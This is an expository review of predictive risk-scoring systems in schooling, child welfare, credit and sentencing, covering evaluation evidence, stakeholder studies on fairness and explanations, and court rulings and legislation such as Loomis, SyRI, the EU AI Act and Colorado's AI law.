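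The researchers compared pupils whose scores were just above a risk threshold with pupils just below it. These pupils are nearly alike, but only those on one side have the higher-risk label, so a jump in graduation rates at the threshold would suggest that the label led schools to do something useful. The best estimates suggested an increase in graduation of a few per cent at most, and the data were also consistent with no effect. This method measures only the effect of the label on pupils near the threshold. It would miss a benefit that reached every pupil, for example if a school improved its teaching because of the system.

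Schools may have lacked effective help to offer. But Perdomo and colleagues argue that even if effective help exists and the predictions are accurate, choosing which schools and districts to support could direct help as efficiently as scoring each child. This is because dropout in Wisconsin depends so heavily on pupils' surroundings.

In an invented example, two schools have 1,000 pupils each. At the first, half the pupils have a 40% risk of dropping out and half have a 20% risk. At the second, the risks are 8% and 2%. A state with 1,000 places on a support programme would give them all to pupils at the first school whether it ranked individuals or schools by risk, so the individual scores would not change who got a place.

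The conclusion depends on the number of places. With only 500 places, ranking individuals would reach 200 of the pupils who would otherwise drop out, while choosing pupils at random within the first school would reach 150. Individual scores are therefore most valuable when help is scarce and risk varies greatly within each school. Even then, a state would have to weigh the benefit of reaching 50 more of these pupils against the cost of the system and the effects of labelling children as likely failures.

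### The case against deciding by individual prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) extend these doubts to any system that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. They identify seven recurring flaws. Good predictions may not lead to good interventions, the recorded outcome may not be the one that matters, and the population may change. Some outcomes are hard to predict, and errors may fall more heavily on some groups. People often have no real way to contest a decision, and they may change their behaviour to get a better score.

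Each of these flaws was already known. The argument is strong because they recur in very different systems, which suggests that better engineering will not remove them all. In Zhang and Coston's summary of the conclusion, developers bear the burden of justifying the use of these systems.

Human judgement may be worse than a predictive tool, and there is plenty of evidence that it can be poor. Grimon and Mills calculate that most children in California with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that, before the Allegheny tool, screeners were 9 to 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment. An agency that rejects a biased tool may return to biased decisions, as Amsterdam did when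 it stopped its pilot.

But the reply has to hold for the particular tool and people involved. In Dane County the judge did better than the recommendations. In the larger Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. The estimate is indirect because the law did not allow an algorithm to decide by itself. The workers' success seems to have depended partly on looking beyond the predicted risk to whether an investigation would do any good, which supports one of Wang and colleagues' points.

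The reply also assumes that someone has to rank individuals, by machine or by judgement. Wisconsin could instead give extra money to struggling schools, and a court could release everyone charged with certain minor offences. These policies avoid individual prediction, but some help goes to people who don't need it, and some people who need it miss out.

Wang and colleagues therefore make a stronger case for demanding evidence than for rejecting every such system. The Colorado trial partly met that demand, and it delayed the tool's introduction by at most 17 months. Allegheny County instead introduced its tool for every eligible report at once, and researchers were still disagreeing about its effects ten years later.

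## Interviews, surveys and participation: what stakeholders say they need

A trial can show whether a prediction tool makes children safer, but researchers have to ask families how they feel about being scored and screeners what they would rather see on their screens. For a long time, few researchers did. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (2020) found only one study in its collection that had asked child-welfare workers about their concerns and needs. Most samples are still small and recruited through researchers' contacts, so they are better evidence of what people object to than of how many people object.

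### Developers without the data to check for bias

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at 10 large companies, then surveyed 267 people in the industry. They found that academic work on fairness mostly treats the dataset as given and adjusts the model, while product teams usually try to improve the data. Among respondents whose teams had tried to correct a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data. The right data can be hard to find. An engineer working on automated essay scoring said that scoring African American students fairly requires examples of their high-scoring essays, which were rare in the data. The team did not know how to find more without paying people to score every essay.

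Many teams also didn't know which groups their users belonged to. In American schools, local policies and privacy law typically stop companies from collecting each pupil's race or gender. One team working on automated hiring built a program that guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, then decided not to use it. In tests on recorded data, setting a separate threshold for each group did at least as well as more elaborate fairness methods. But developers can't apply these thresholds without knowing which group each person belongs to.

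Teams often learned about bias from angry customers. In the survey, 51% of respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams found serious problems only after release. Only 21% said their team gave fairness a high priority, and 36% said it gave fairness no priority. The interviewees were probably more motivated than most developers, because the researchers sought out teams whose products had been in the news for bias. Many worked on chatbots, translation or web search, where less is at stake than at a child-welfare hotline. But Holstein and colleagues note that Veale and colleagues found similar gaps between research and practice among people working on predictive policing and the detection of child mistreatment in the public sector.

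### Screeners who need an answer to a different question

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at Allegheny County's hotline. After about five years of use, the county's screening tool was still a source of tension, and many workers saw its design as a missed opportunity.

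Part of the trouble was that the tool does not predict what workers have to decide. It estimates the chance that a child will enter foster care in the future, while the screener must decide whether today's allegation needs an investigation. A family with a long record might get a high score even if the caller reports something minor. A more accurate model would not fix this, because it would still predict foster care entry rather than the need for an investigation. Workers also considered details that the model lacked, and they felt pressure from the organisation over how they used the score. The county therefore cannot assume that a screener who agrees with the tool trusts it.

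Some workers welcome a tool's advice but resent being forced to act on it. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) describes a simpler tool that child-welfare staff use to assess whether foster children over 10 are at risk of sex trafficking. Of the 20 people interviewed, 14 appreciated that it taught new caseworkers the warning signs. Three quarters valued it as a guide but were frustrated that certain answers forced them to report the case.

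In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied which explanations would help such staff. They worked for a year with 19 screeners in a Colorado county that was introducing a model similar to Allegheny's. In simulated meetings, teams tended to ignore the score when it contradicted their intuition, and one team said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately. The researchers then built several displays and tested them with 13 of the screeners and 12 data or social scientists. The table shows the share of analysed cases in which each group called each display helpful.

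| Display | Screeners | Data and social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| How much each fact raised or lowered this child's score | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Facts and outcomes for past children with the same score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| What the score would be if a fact changed | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Which facts matter most to the model overall | 0% | 0% |

The screeners had asked for "what-if" explanations in earlier interviews but seldom found the display helpful. They worried that people would read it as advice on what to change in a family, which the model could not support. They also rejected a display of similar past cases because basing decisions on those cases could repeat old biases.

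Even the most popular display initially showed too much. The model used 461 facts, most of which hardly affected the score, so the researchers cut the displayed list to ten. *The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect this complaint. It cites research in which radiologists based decisions on two to six cues and pathologists on one to four, and irrelevant information made experts' decisions worse.

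Zytek and colleagues did not test whether any display improved decisions, so the ratings do not show this. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting the model was that they agreed with its score. But a screener who follows a score only when it matches their own view would make the same decisions without it.

Before designing the displays, the researchers ruled out three possible problems as irrelevant to child-welfare screening: workers might not know the consequences of their decisions, the model might predict something unhelpful, and workers might lack protection from blame. They thought workers' training covered the consequences, and they dismissed the concern about predictions because the model's developers, who included one of the researchers, had designed it to be relevant. But Allegheny's screeners complained about what their tool predicts, and caseworkers elsewhere have said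 that they fear blame.

### Families who distrust the agency

Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, held seven online workshops with 35 people. Most were caseworkers or parents with experience of the child welfare system, and some were both. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current predictive models would lead to better outcomes, 8 were neutral and 5 agreed. One participant trusted child-welfare agencies to make unbiased decisions, and 26 did not. A better model would probably not satisfy these participants, because they mainly objected to what agencies do to families. One mother, for example, had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency investigated her and removed her child.

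Participants also interpreted the records differently from the people who build models. The head of a private agency said that six open cases show six times when the system failed to help a family, whereas a risk model would normally count them as a sign of danger from the parents. Many participants therefore wanted to use the data to evaluate agencies, caseworkers and the people who report families. Others suggested a tool to show teachers and doctors when not to make a report.

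Some stakeholders wanted predictions to be used to decide who gets help instead of who gets investigated. But others feared that even this would expose families to more surveillance, since people who use more services also get reported more often. A few thought models could reduce individual workers' biases while larger reforms were under way. Caseworkers worried that they could be blamed if a child died after they had disagreed with a high risk score.

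These participants may be more critical than most families, because the researchers recruited many of them through an organisation for parents affected by the system. Their doubts are also compatible with the Colorado trial in which children had fewer hospital admissions for injuries, because hospital records do not include the fear, stigma and home searches that the parents described.

### When affected people write the fairness criteria

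Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, asked 12 parents and social workers what would make a child-maltreatment model fair. Participants slightly preferred equalised odds to demographic parity or to leaving out sensitive facts such as race. When they compared individual cases, they agreed little in most scenarios on whether the model should treat them alike. This makes individual fairness very hard to apply, because it needs an accepted measure of how alike two people are.

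In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) let 18 people without AI training write their own fairness criteria for a credit-rating model. In sessions of about 95 minutes, each participant first described fairness in their own words and then saw eight standard metrics as examples. Participants turned their ideas into measurable rules with help from a researcher and a program that tested the model against those rules.

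The participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen used a standard metric unchanged, 8 combined several, 6 were new measures of outcomes, and 18 concerned procedure, meaning how the model uses the facts it has. One participant applied equality of opportunity to people in unskilled jobs:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, unskilled job) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, any other job)

Here Y = 1 means the person's credit is good, and Ŷ = 1 means the model predicts it is. Only 2 of the 15 criteria that used a standard metric concerned age or gender. An audit limited to legally protected groups would not have covered most of what these participants wanted to check.

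More than half of the procedural criteria banned certain facts from the model. Others dealt with how much each fact should count. One participant wanted the model to use credit history and savings, with these limits on the weights w:

w(gender) = 0, w(age) = 0, and w(credit history) greater than any other weight

A developer can check this rule by reading the weights of a simple model such as logistic regression. Checking it in a black-box model is much harder, because a feature attribution of zero does not prove that the model doesn't use the feature. Some ideas of fairness are therefore easier to enforce in an interpretable model.

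A rule about procedure may not produce the outcome that the person who proposed it wants. If a developer removes gender from a model's inputs, other facts can stand in for it, and removing an informative fact can leave a disadvantaged group worse off. Participants who combined metrics required the model to pass all of them at once, which may be impossible when groups have different base rates. Thirteen participants, however, set priorities among their criteria, for example by saying how many the model had to pass. This gives a developer some guidance when the model cannot pass them all.

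The study shows that people without technical training can, with help, write precise criteria. Its participants were recruited through a university's contacts and had no loan at stake, so it does not show which criteria borrowers in general would choose.

### Whether people understand the metrics they choose

An agency that lets people choose a fairness metric needs to know whether they understand it. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested this with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Participants used a dashboard to examine an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The researchers had built common biases into records of 10,000 invented candidates, so they could check participants' answers.

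Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the group that fared worst on a characteristic of their choice. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the characteristic ("gender") instead of the group ("female"), and the other 14 were wrong. The median score on a test of how the dashboard and its metrics worked was only 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. Time spent on the tasks predicted who would find the bias, but these scores did not. The dashboard showed which groups scored worst, so people could find the bias without understanding the metrics.

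People were also poor judges of their own understanding. How well they thought they understood the tool correlated more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26). The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers. Everyone used the dashboard for a single short session, so their understanding might improve with practice.

Verheyden and colleagues suggest testing people's understanding before deciding how much weight their opinions get in a group decision. This would stop a confident participant from misleading the others, for instance by reading a metric backwards. However, it would give the most influence to people who are good with numbers. A mother who misreads a ratio may still know better than the other participants what a needless investigation does to a family. Organisers could avoid this by using the test to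 decide who needs another explanation, without reducing the weight of anyone's vote.

### Why people rely on systems they say they would not trust

Mihut, Pantea and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, surveyed 287 people in Romania, just over half of them dental professionals. The others were lawyers, forensic doctors, and healthcare stakeholders such as administrators and patient representatives. Of the respondents, 87.8% said they would not trust an AI recommendation if they could not verify its reasoning, and 91.3% wanted developers to test systems on diverse patients before authorisation. The sample does not represent the Romanian public, since the researchers recruited through professional networks and about two thirds of respondents were from the Bucharest area. Many respondents also had little preparation, since only 25.2% had attended a course or conference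 on AI.

In experiments, people often follow recommendations they have not verified, as clinicians did with a biased model's predictions. A dentist who wants to be able to check a system's reasoning may still rarely do so when busy. An explanation can also be mistaken for verification. A highlighted X-ray shows which areas influenced the model, but not whether the diagnosis is right. People who insist on an explanation may therefore become less careful once they get one.

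People can also benefit from a tool without following its scores. In Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial, teams with the tool did not investigate more high-scoring children than teams without it did. But the children investigated by teams with the tool had more past hospital visits that suggested maltreatment, although the teams could not see medical records.

Surveys may be a better guide to whether professionals will adopt a system than to how they will use it. In Romania, 74.0% of respondents said they would refrain from using AI if legal liability remained unclear. A clinic has time to consider liability before buying a system, but a clinician has to decide how far to trust a recommendation while treating a patient.

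Experts also disagree about how much explanations matter. *Realizing the promise of machine learning in precision oncology* (Nittas, Ormond and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 specialists in cancer treatment based on the genetics of a tumour. Participants often linked explainability to trust, but two called it overrated and said it would reduce a model's performance. The reduction is usually small for tables of ordinary facts about people, though it may be larger for complicated molecular data. Participants also believed that strong evidence, meeting the same standard as for any other medical procedure, would probably increase trust.

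### Workshops, vetoes and token participation

Participatory design began around the 1970s with Scandinavian researchers who wanted workers to have more power over the technology they used. Stapleton and colleagues note that later projects differ widely in who takes part and what they can decide. Few projects let participants decide whether a system should exist, and in many, people can only comment on one that an agency already intends to build. Brown and colleagues, for example, worked with a child-welfare agency and asked workers and community members about specific design choices.

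People have sometimes organised to block a predictive model, as parents and teachers did in St Paul, Minnesota, with an algorithm for identifying children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system. Stapleton and colleagues point to a more formal veto. Some laws require elected representatives to approve surveillance technology, and these laws could also cover predictive models.

Critics object that consulting people without giving them the power to refuse a system can make it look as if the public has approved it. One workshop participant suspected that the researchers were collecting objections so that developers could prepare answers and sell more tools. The researchers had explained that they were independent of any agency, but thought such suspicions were justified because most earlier research had helped agencies or worked with them. In Amsterdam, the council representing welfare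 recipients got the city to change its model but could not stop the pilot.

Consultation can still prevent mistakes. Cheng and colleagues describe an algorithm for setting school start times in Boston, meant to cut bus costs, improve racial equity and suit pupils' sleep needs. It failed to win enough support because it ignored the burden on parents with children at different schools, especially parents with low incomes and inflexible jobs. A few conversations with such parents would probably have revealed the problem. An agency could show that its consultation is more than a formality by saying in advance which objections would make it change or abandon the plan.

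A veto would be more powerful, but someone has to decide who holds it. Parents under investigation and children in danger can have opposing interests. If parents alone held it, the children the hotline is supposed to protect would have no say. The child-welfare workshops excluded anyone under 18 and included only one former foster youth and one adoptee.

### Where one group's trust costs another's

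Some measures that would reassure one group would give another a reason for distrust.

| Measure | Who wants it | Who may object |
|---|---|---|
| Let caseworkers override the score | Caseworkers who want to use their own judgement | Families who think that discretion preserves workers' biases |
| Use agency data to evaluate caseworkers | Parents who want to hold the agency to account | Caseworkers who already fear blame |
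| Collect data on race and gender | Developers who need to test for bias | People who want such facts kept out of the system |
| Require certification before dentists use AI | 78.9% of the lawyers in the Romanian survey | Some dental professionals, of whom 52.3% supported it |

The Romanian lawyers and dental professionals also disagreed about who should be responsible for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis. Among the lawyers, 45.7% held the healthcare institution responsible, compared with 20.1% of the dental professionals. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 77.4% of the whole sample held the clinician responsible.

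Evidence can settle some of the dispute over overrides, but only for a particular place. Discretion had opposite effects in Allegheny County and Kentucky.

Collecting sensitive data for audits but keeping them out of the model would partly resolve the conflict over their use. One of Luo and colleagues' participants, who wanted to exclude gender, was open to collecting it for statistical purposes. Researchers have proposed encryption that would restrict the data to this use, but developers told Holstein and colleagues that it would be hard to convince people that the data were safe. Restricting the data to audits would also rule out separate thresholds for different groups, because the system would need a person's group to apply them.

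## What courts and lawmakers have required

Courts have mostly dealt with how scoring systems are explained, including whether people can learn how a system scored them and whether its maker can keep that secret. Legislators have also imposed duties concerning data, accuracy, oversight and discrimination.

### A sentence and a secret formula

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores in the high-risk range on all three scales, and the judge cited them among the reasons for ruling out probation. Northpointe kept the weights in COMPAS secret, so Loomis argued that he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information.

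In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected this argument. Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times police had arrested him, and could challenge any mistakes. But he could not see how much each answer counted, which a points score would have shown him.

The judges did limit how courts use the scores. A court may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. The sentencing judge must give other reasons that are enough to support the sentence. The presentence report must also state that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that nobody has validated COMPAS for Wisconsin, that some studies question its treatment of minorities,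 and that its makers did not design it for sentencing.

These warnings are for the judge, and defendants still learn nothing about the formula. The limits are also hard to enforce. The trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this. Other judges could say the same, and nobody could check whether it was true. Experiments with biased predictions also give reason to doubt that professionals can discount a faulty score.

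### Fraud detection in the Netherlands

A Dutch court was more concerned about secrecy in a case about SyRI (System Risk Indication), which let government bodies combine their records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Campaign groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state. The state refused to publish the risk model or its indicators because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also had no duty to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

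On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found the system too opaque for anyone to verify. The court could not tell, for example, whether the state had done enough to prevent discrimination against people with low incomes or a migrant background.

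The court in The Hague held secrecy against the state, whereas in Wisconsin it mainly disadvantaged the defendant. But the Dutch ruling dealt with the legislation as a whole and gave no flagged person an explanation of their own case.

### Credit scores and trade secrets

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affects them. Where the law allows such a decision, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

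The first of two important cases concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender turned down a loan applicant after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. The agency told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency must therefore give the applicant information about the logic behind the score. Otherwise, the agency could say it made no decision, and the lender could say it did not know how the score worked.

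The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), concerned what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts equal weight. It also sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

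A Vienna court asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose to a woman it had scored. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The agency would also provide a list of scores from the six months before and after her own so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or an account of every step would not be enough. The Vienna court could, however, accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result.

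If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. A country cannot decide this in advance, so EU law overrides an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

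The ruling makes explanations easier to understand but harder for the recipient to check. A customer can use a plain explanation to contest a refusal, but only someone with access to the model can confirm that the explanation is true, so her protection depends on an authority or court with the skills to test a model. The words "actually applied" may also cause trouble for companies that use post-hoc explanations, which can misdescribe the model.

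### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems that apply before anyone complains about a decision. Examples in the European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, include scoring exams, sorting job applications and credit scoring, which the Act lists in Annex III. According to the guide, it may be difficult to tell whether a system treated someone unfairly when nobody can find out why it made a prediction. This difficulty is greater for individual complaints than for group comparisons like ProPublica's.

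The Act's main technical duties fall on providers, the organisations that develop these systems:

- **Data quality (Article 10):** Data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must suit the place and people the system is for. Providers must look for biases and try to correct them.
- **Transparency (Article 13):** Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must be able to interpret its output. The provider's instructions must give its accuracy and limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.
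- **Human oversight (Article 14):** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.
- **Accuracy (Article 15):** The system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and the provider must declare its accuracy. If it keeps learning in use, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, which is a form of decision dependency.

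The EU AI Act's transparency duty helps the deployer more than the person being scored, but Article 86 gives that person a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to most Annex III uses if the decision significantly affects the person and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's right, it also covers decisions that are not fully automated, so an agency cannot avoid it by having an official approve each score.

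The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) amended the AI Act in July 2026. A new Article 4a allows developers and deployers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when other data would not work. This helps product teams that do not know which groups their users belong to. But they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, so they would need to collect more to notice if the bias later reversed, as it did in Amsterdam's welfare model. The deletion rule suits a one-off correction to the training data better than separate thresholds for each group, which require knowing each person's group.

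### Sixteen more months

The amendment also moved the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The main argument for the delay is that companies lacked the technical standards they needed. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers manage quality, and were still developing the rest. In a draft of the amendment, the Council of the European Union (2026) wrote that national authorities and the arrangements for checking systems were also late.

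One objection is that people will go without the Act's protections for another 16 months. The GDPR still covers fully automated credit refusals but offers less to someone whose score an official has reviewed. Article 86 of the Act would help that person, but it depends on the same list of high-risk systems, so they will probably have to wait for it too.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite complaint, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the delay only postpones the difficulty. Both objections have some merit. It would have been unreasonable to penalise companies for not meeting requirements that nobody had yet spelled out, but after two missed deadlines, a new date does not guarantee that the standards will be ready.

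### Two kinds of discrimination in American law

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised the second kind in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a company required diplomas and test scores for jobs that employees without them were already doing well.

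An employment disparate impact case has three steps. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the worker can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

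Suppose a perfectly accurate test finds that 50% of one group and 35% of another are qualified. The ratio of selection rates is 0.70, below the regulators' warning level of 0.80, but the employer could defend the test as necessary for the job. The law therefore starts from something like demographic parity but does not require it. The existence of many equally accurate models matters legally at the third step, where a worker could point to one with a smaller gap.

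An employer cannot close the gap with separate thresholds, although this correction worked well when tried on recorded data. Since 1991, federal law has banned the use of different cutoff scores on employment tests according to race, sex and other protected characteristics.

Discarding the results can also be illegal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Court allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. By analogy, choosing a fairer model before using it should be legally safer than adjusting its scores afterwards, but it is uncertain how far courts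 will accept the comparison.

Judges may be more tolerant of using group membership when it makes predictions more accurate. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his gender into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin replied that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both. But Loomis had not claimed a violation of equal protection. In an earlier equal protection case, the US Supreme Court struck down different minimum ages for men and women to buy weak beer, even though the state had statistics to support the difference.

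### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Under the regulation that implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender may choose the reasons in several ways. For example, it can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just qualified, or furthest below applicants as a whole. The two methods give different reasons with these invented points.

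| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 45 | 35 |
| Existing debt | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Time at address | 10 | 15 | 12 |

The main reason is payment history under the first method, with the applicant 15 points short, and debt under the second, with the applicant 12 points short. As with SHAP, the explanation depends on the comparison group, and the applicant may never learn which group was used. The rule still gives applicants something specific to dispute, such as a debt they have already repaid.

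### Washington and Colorado

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, although workers can still sue under the employment statute. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He singled out Colorado's 2024 law, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. That could happen if a developer altered scores to equalise groups, but changing a threshold leaves the scores unchanged.

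Colorado's law would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems, but it never took effect. The AI company xAI sued to block it, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026), though existing anti-discrimination law still applies. The replacement divides liability between developers and users according to fault (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

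Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential public services. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when they use such a tool. After an unfavourable decision, companies have 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language. The person can then correct wrong data, but not the score, and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the power to change the decision, and must consider the available evidence rather than default to the tool's output.

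Colorado's law lets companies withhold trade secrets if they tell the person that they have withheld something. The company makes the initial decision about what to disclose, whereas in the EU an authority or court decides in a disputed case. Colorado's law probably does not cover scores like those in the state's child-welfare trials, because an investigation is not a service that a family seeks.

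Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law. EPIC, a privacy group, criticises it for exempting many industries and not letting people sue. A federal court barred the attorney general from enforcing the old law or its replacement until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended.

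Meanwhile, the attorney general was drafting detailed rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses should have at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

### Which duties one can measure

Some of these duties correspond to quantities that researchers already measure, but the law usually leaves open how good a result must be.

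| Duty | What one can measure | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the AI Act | AUROC, error rates, calibration | Which measure matters, and what level is adequate |
| Representative data under the AI Act | Each group's share of the data, and the model's errors for each group | How close is close enough |
| No unjustified disparate impact | Ratio of selection rates | Whether business necessity justifies the gap |
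| Specific reasons for refusing credit | Whether the reasons match the model's calculation | Which comparison to use |
| An intelligible explanation | Whether recipients can tell what would change the result | How much understanding is enough |
| Human oversight or review | How often people follow right predictions and override wrong ones | How many mistakes a reviewer may miss |
| A COMPAS score that does not decide the sentence | The average effect of showing scores in randomly chosen cases | Whether it decided one person's sentence |

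The gap between what the law requires and what researchers can measure is widest for human oversight. An inspector can confirm that a reviewer has training and the authority to overrule a score, but a reviewer with both may still approve every mistake. It would be more informative to measure appropriate reliance, meaning whether reviewers accept correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. But that requires knowing which predictions were wrong, which is often unclear because decisions based on the predictions can affect the outcomes (decision dependency).

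None of these laws specifies whether a model must satisfy equalised odds or calibration, which usually conflict. The unfinished European standards could specify a measure, which would give companies a clear target. But a technical committee, instead of an elected legislature, would then decide which people bear more of the errors.
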